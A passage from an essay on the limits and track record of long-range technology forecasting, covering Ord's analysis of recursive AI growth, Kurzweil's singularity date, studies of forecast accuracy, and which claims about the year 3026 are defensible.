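People who expect rapid progress can accept all these limits. Ord points out that a growth model can be useful even if it holds only over a limited range, since an S-curve may level off many orders of magnitude above where it began. Very fast growth would reach its ceiling sooner than slow growth, but that ceiling would not necessarily be lower.

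Ord also describes what might end a period of faster-than-exponential growth. He calls the time AI takes to help build better AI the generation time. Suppose each round makes AI twice as capable, and the rounds take 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 days. If the time kept halving for ever, infinitely many rounds would fit into 64 days. If no round can take less than a day, growth becomes an ordinary exponential on day 63, with one doubling a day until something else limits it. Ord shows that growth can become infinite at a finite date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero.

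Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns requires much less improvement in computing than a thousand-year trend. If computing doubled every two years from 2026 to 2045, his date for the singularity, it would improve about 700-fold and still be more than 100 doublings below Lloyd's limit. In 2001, Kurzweil estimated that physical limits would not matter for a couple of centuries, close to the 240 years calculated above.

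Murphy's and Karnofsky's calculations therefore do not refute forecasts for the next twenty years. But being far below the physical limits is only weak support for those forecasts. Aircraft speeds and American energy use both stopped rising far below any limit set by physics, because of cost and demand. Over a few decades, money, research effort and what people want are better guides to growth than physical limits.

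### The record of long-range forecasts

People also forecast by judgement, without fitting a curve. Luke Muehlhauser's *How Feasible Is Long-Range Forecasting?* (Open Philanthropy, 2019) reviews how well this works for forecasts of ten years or more. It finds that the historical record provides little evidence about their accuracy. Many old forecasts are too vague to score, few state a probability, and hardly anyone has compared them with a simple rule such as assuming that nothing will change.

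In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener made one of the more precise attempts, listing 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright reported in 2002 that a panel judged fewer than half of these forecasts to be good and timely, but about 80 percent of those in computing and communications. In those fields, Kahn and Wiener could follow steady trends already under way, which suggests that extrapolation can work over thirty years where such trends exist.

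Philip Tetlock and colleagues published a stricter test in 2023. They scored probabilities that experts had given in 1988 and 1997 for events 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. They chose two slow-changing subjects, the spread of nuclear weapons and changes in national borders, to give the experts a fair chance. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy also fell faster on borders as the time range grew longer.

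These results are mildly encouraging for horizons of a couple of decades, but expertise doesn't always help. Farmer and Lafond note that for several decades, expert forecasts of American nuclear power costs were too low by about a factor of three. They suspect that vested interests often bias such forecasts.

Forecasts of world population have been more accurate. In 1958 the United Nations projected about 6.3 billion people for the year 2000, and the actual number was within a few percent of that. Demographers have an advantage because many of the people who will be alive in forty years have already been born. Von Foerster's formula also used population figures, but it failed once people began to have fewer children, a change that no fitted curve could have predicted.

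None of these tests extends much beyond forty years, or 4 percent of a millennium. Astronomers can make reliable forecasts a thousand years ahead because the motions of the Earth and Moon follow known laws and do not depend on what people discover or decide. NASA publishes a list of solar eclipses up to the year 3000, and the main uncertainty is where on Earth they will be visible, because the planet's rotation varies slightly. Technological progress depends on human discoveries and decisions, so better mathematics alone cannot forecast it in the same way.

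### What can be said about the year 3026

The most reliable claims about the world a thousand years from now are upper bounds. People on Earth will not be using hundreds of thousands of times as much energy as the planet receives from the sun, and no one-kilogram computer will perform 10¹⁰⁰ operations a second. Such claims rest on well-tested physics and hold whether civilisation flourishes or collapses. But the bounds are so loose that they rule out almost none of the futures that people might care about.

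The claim that human genes change slowly is nearly as safe, as long as nobody intervenes. In a thousand years, natural selection would raise the frequency of a typical favoured variant only from 13 to about 15 percent. But the condition is doubtful, because a few people have already edited or selected embryos, and expecting everyone to refrain for a thousand years is a bold forecast about technology and law.

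It is reasonable to expect, though not certain, that machines will surpass people in most kinds of intellectual work before 3026. Even slow progress could add up to a large advance in that time, so the expectation does not depend on an exact growth rate. It does assume that progress keeps a minimum pace and never stops permanently, and nobody knows how to put a reliable probability on either condition over so long a period.

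Claims about levels, or about dates in the distant future, have no comparable support. Someone who says that technology will be a billion times more powerful in 3026 has chosen a growth rate, a curve and a unit, and a small change in any of them gives a very different number. Adams and von Foerster both extended trends that had looked regular to them, and both forecast the wrong date, Adams from 116 years ahead and von Foerster from 66.
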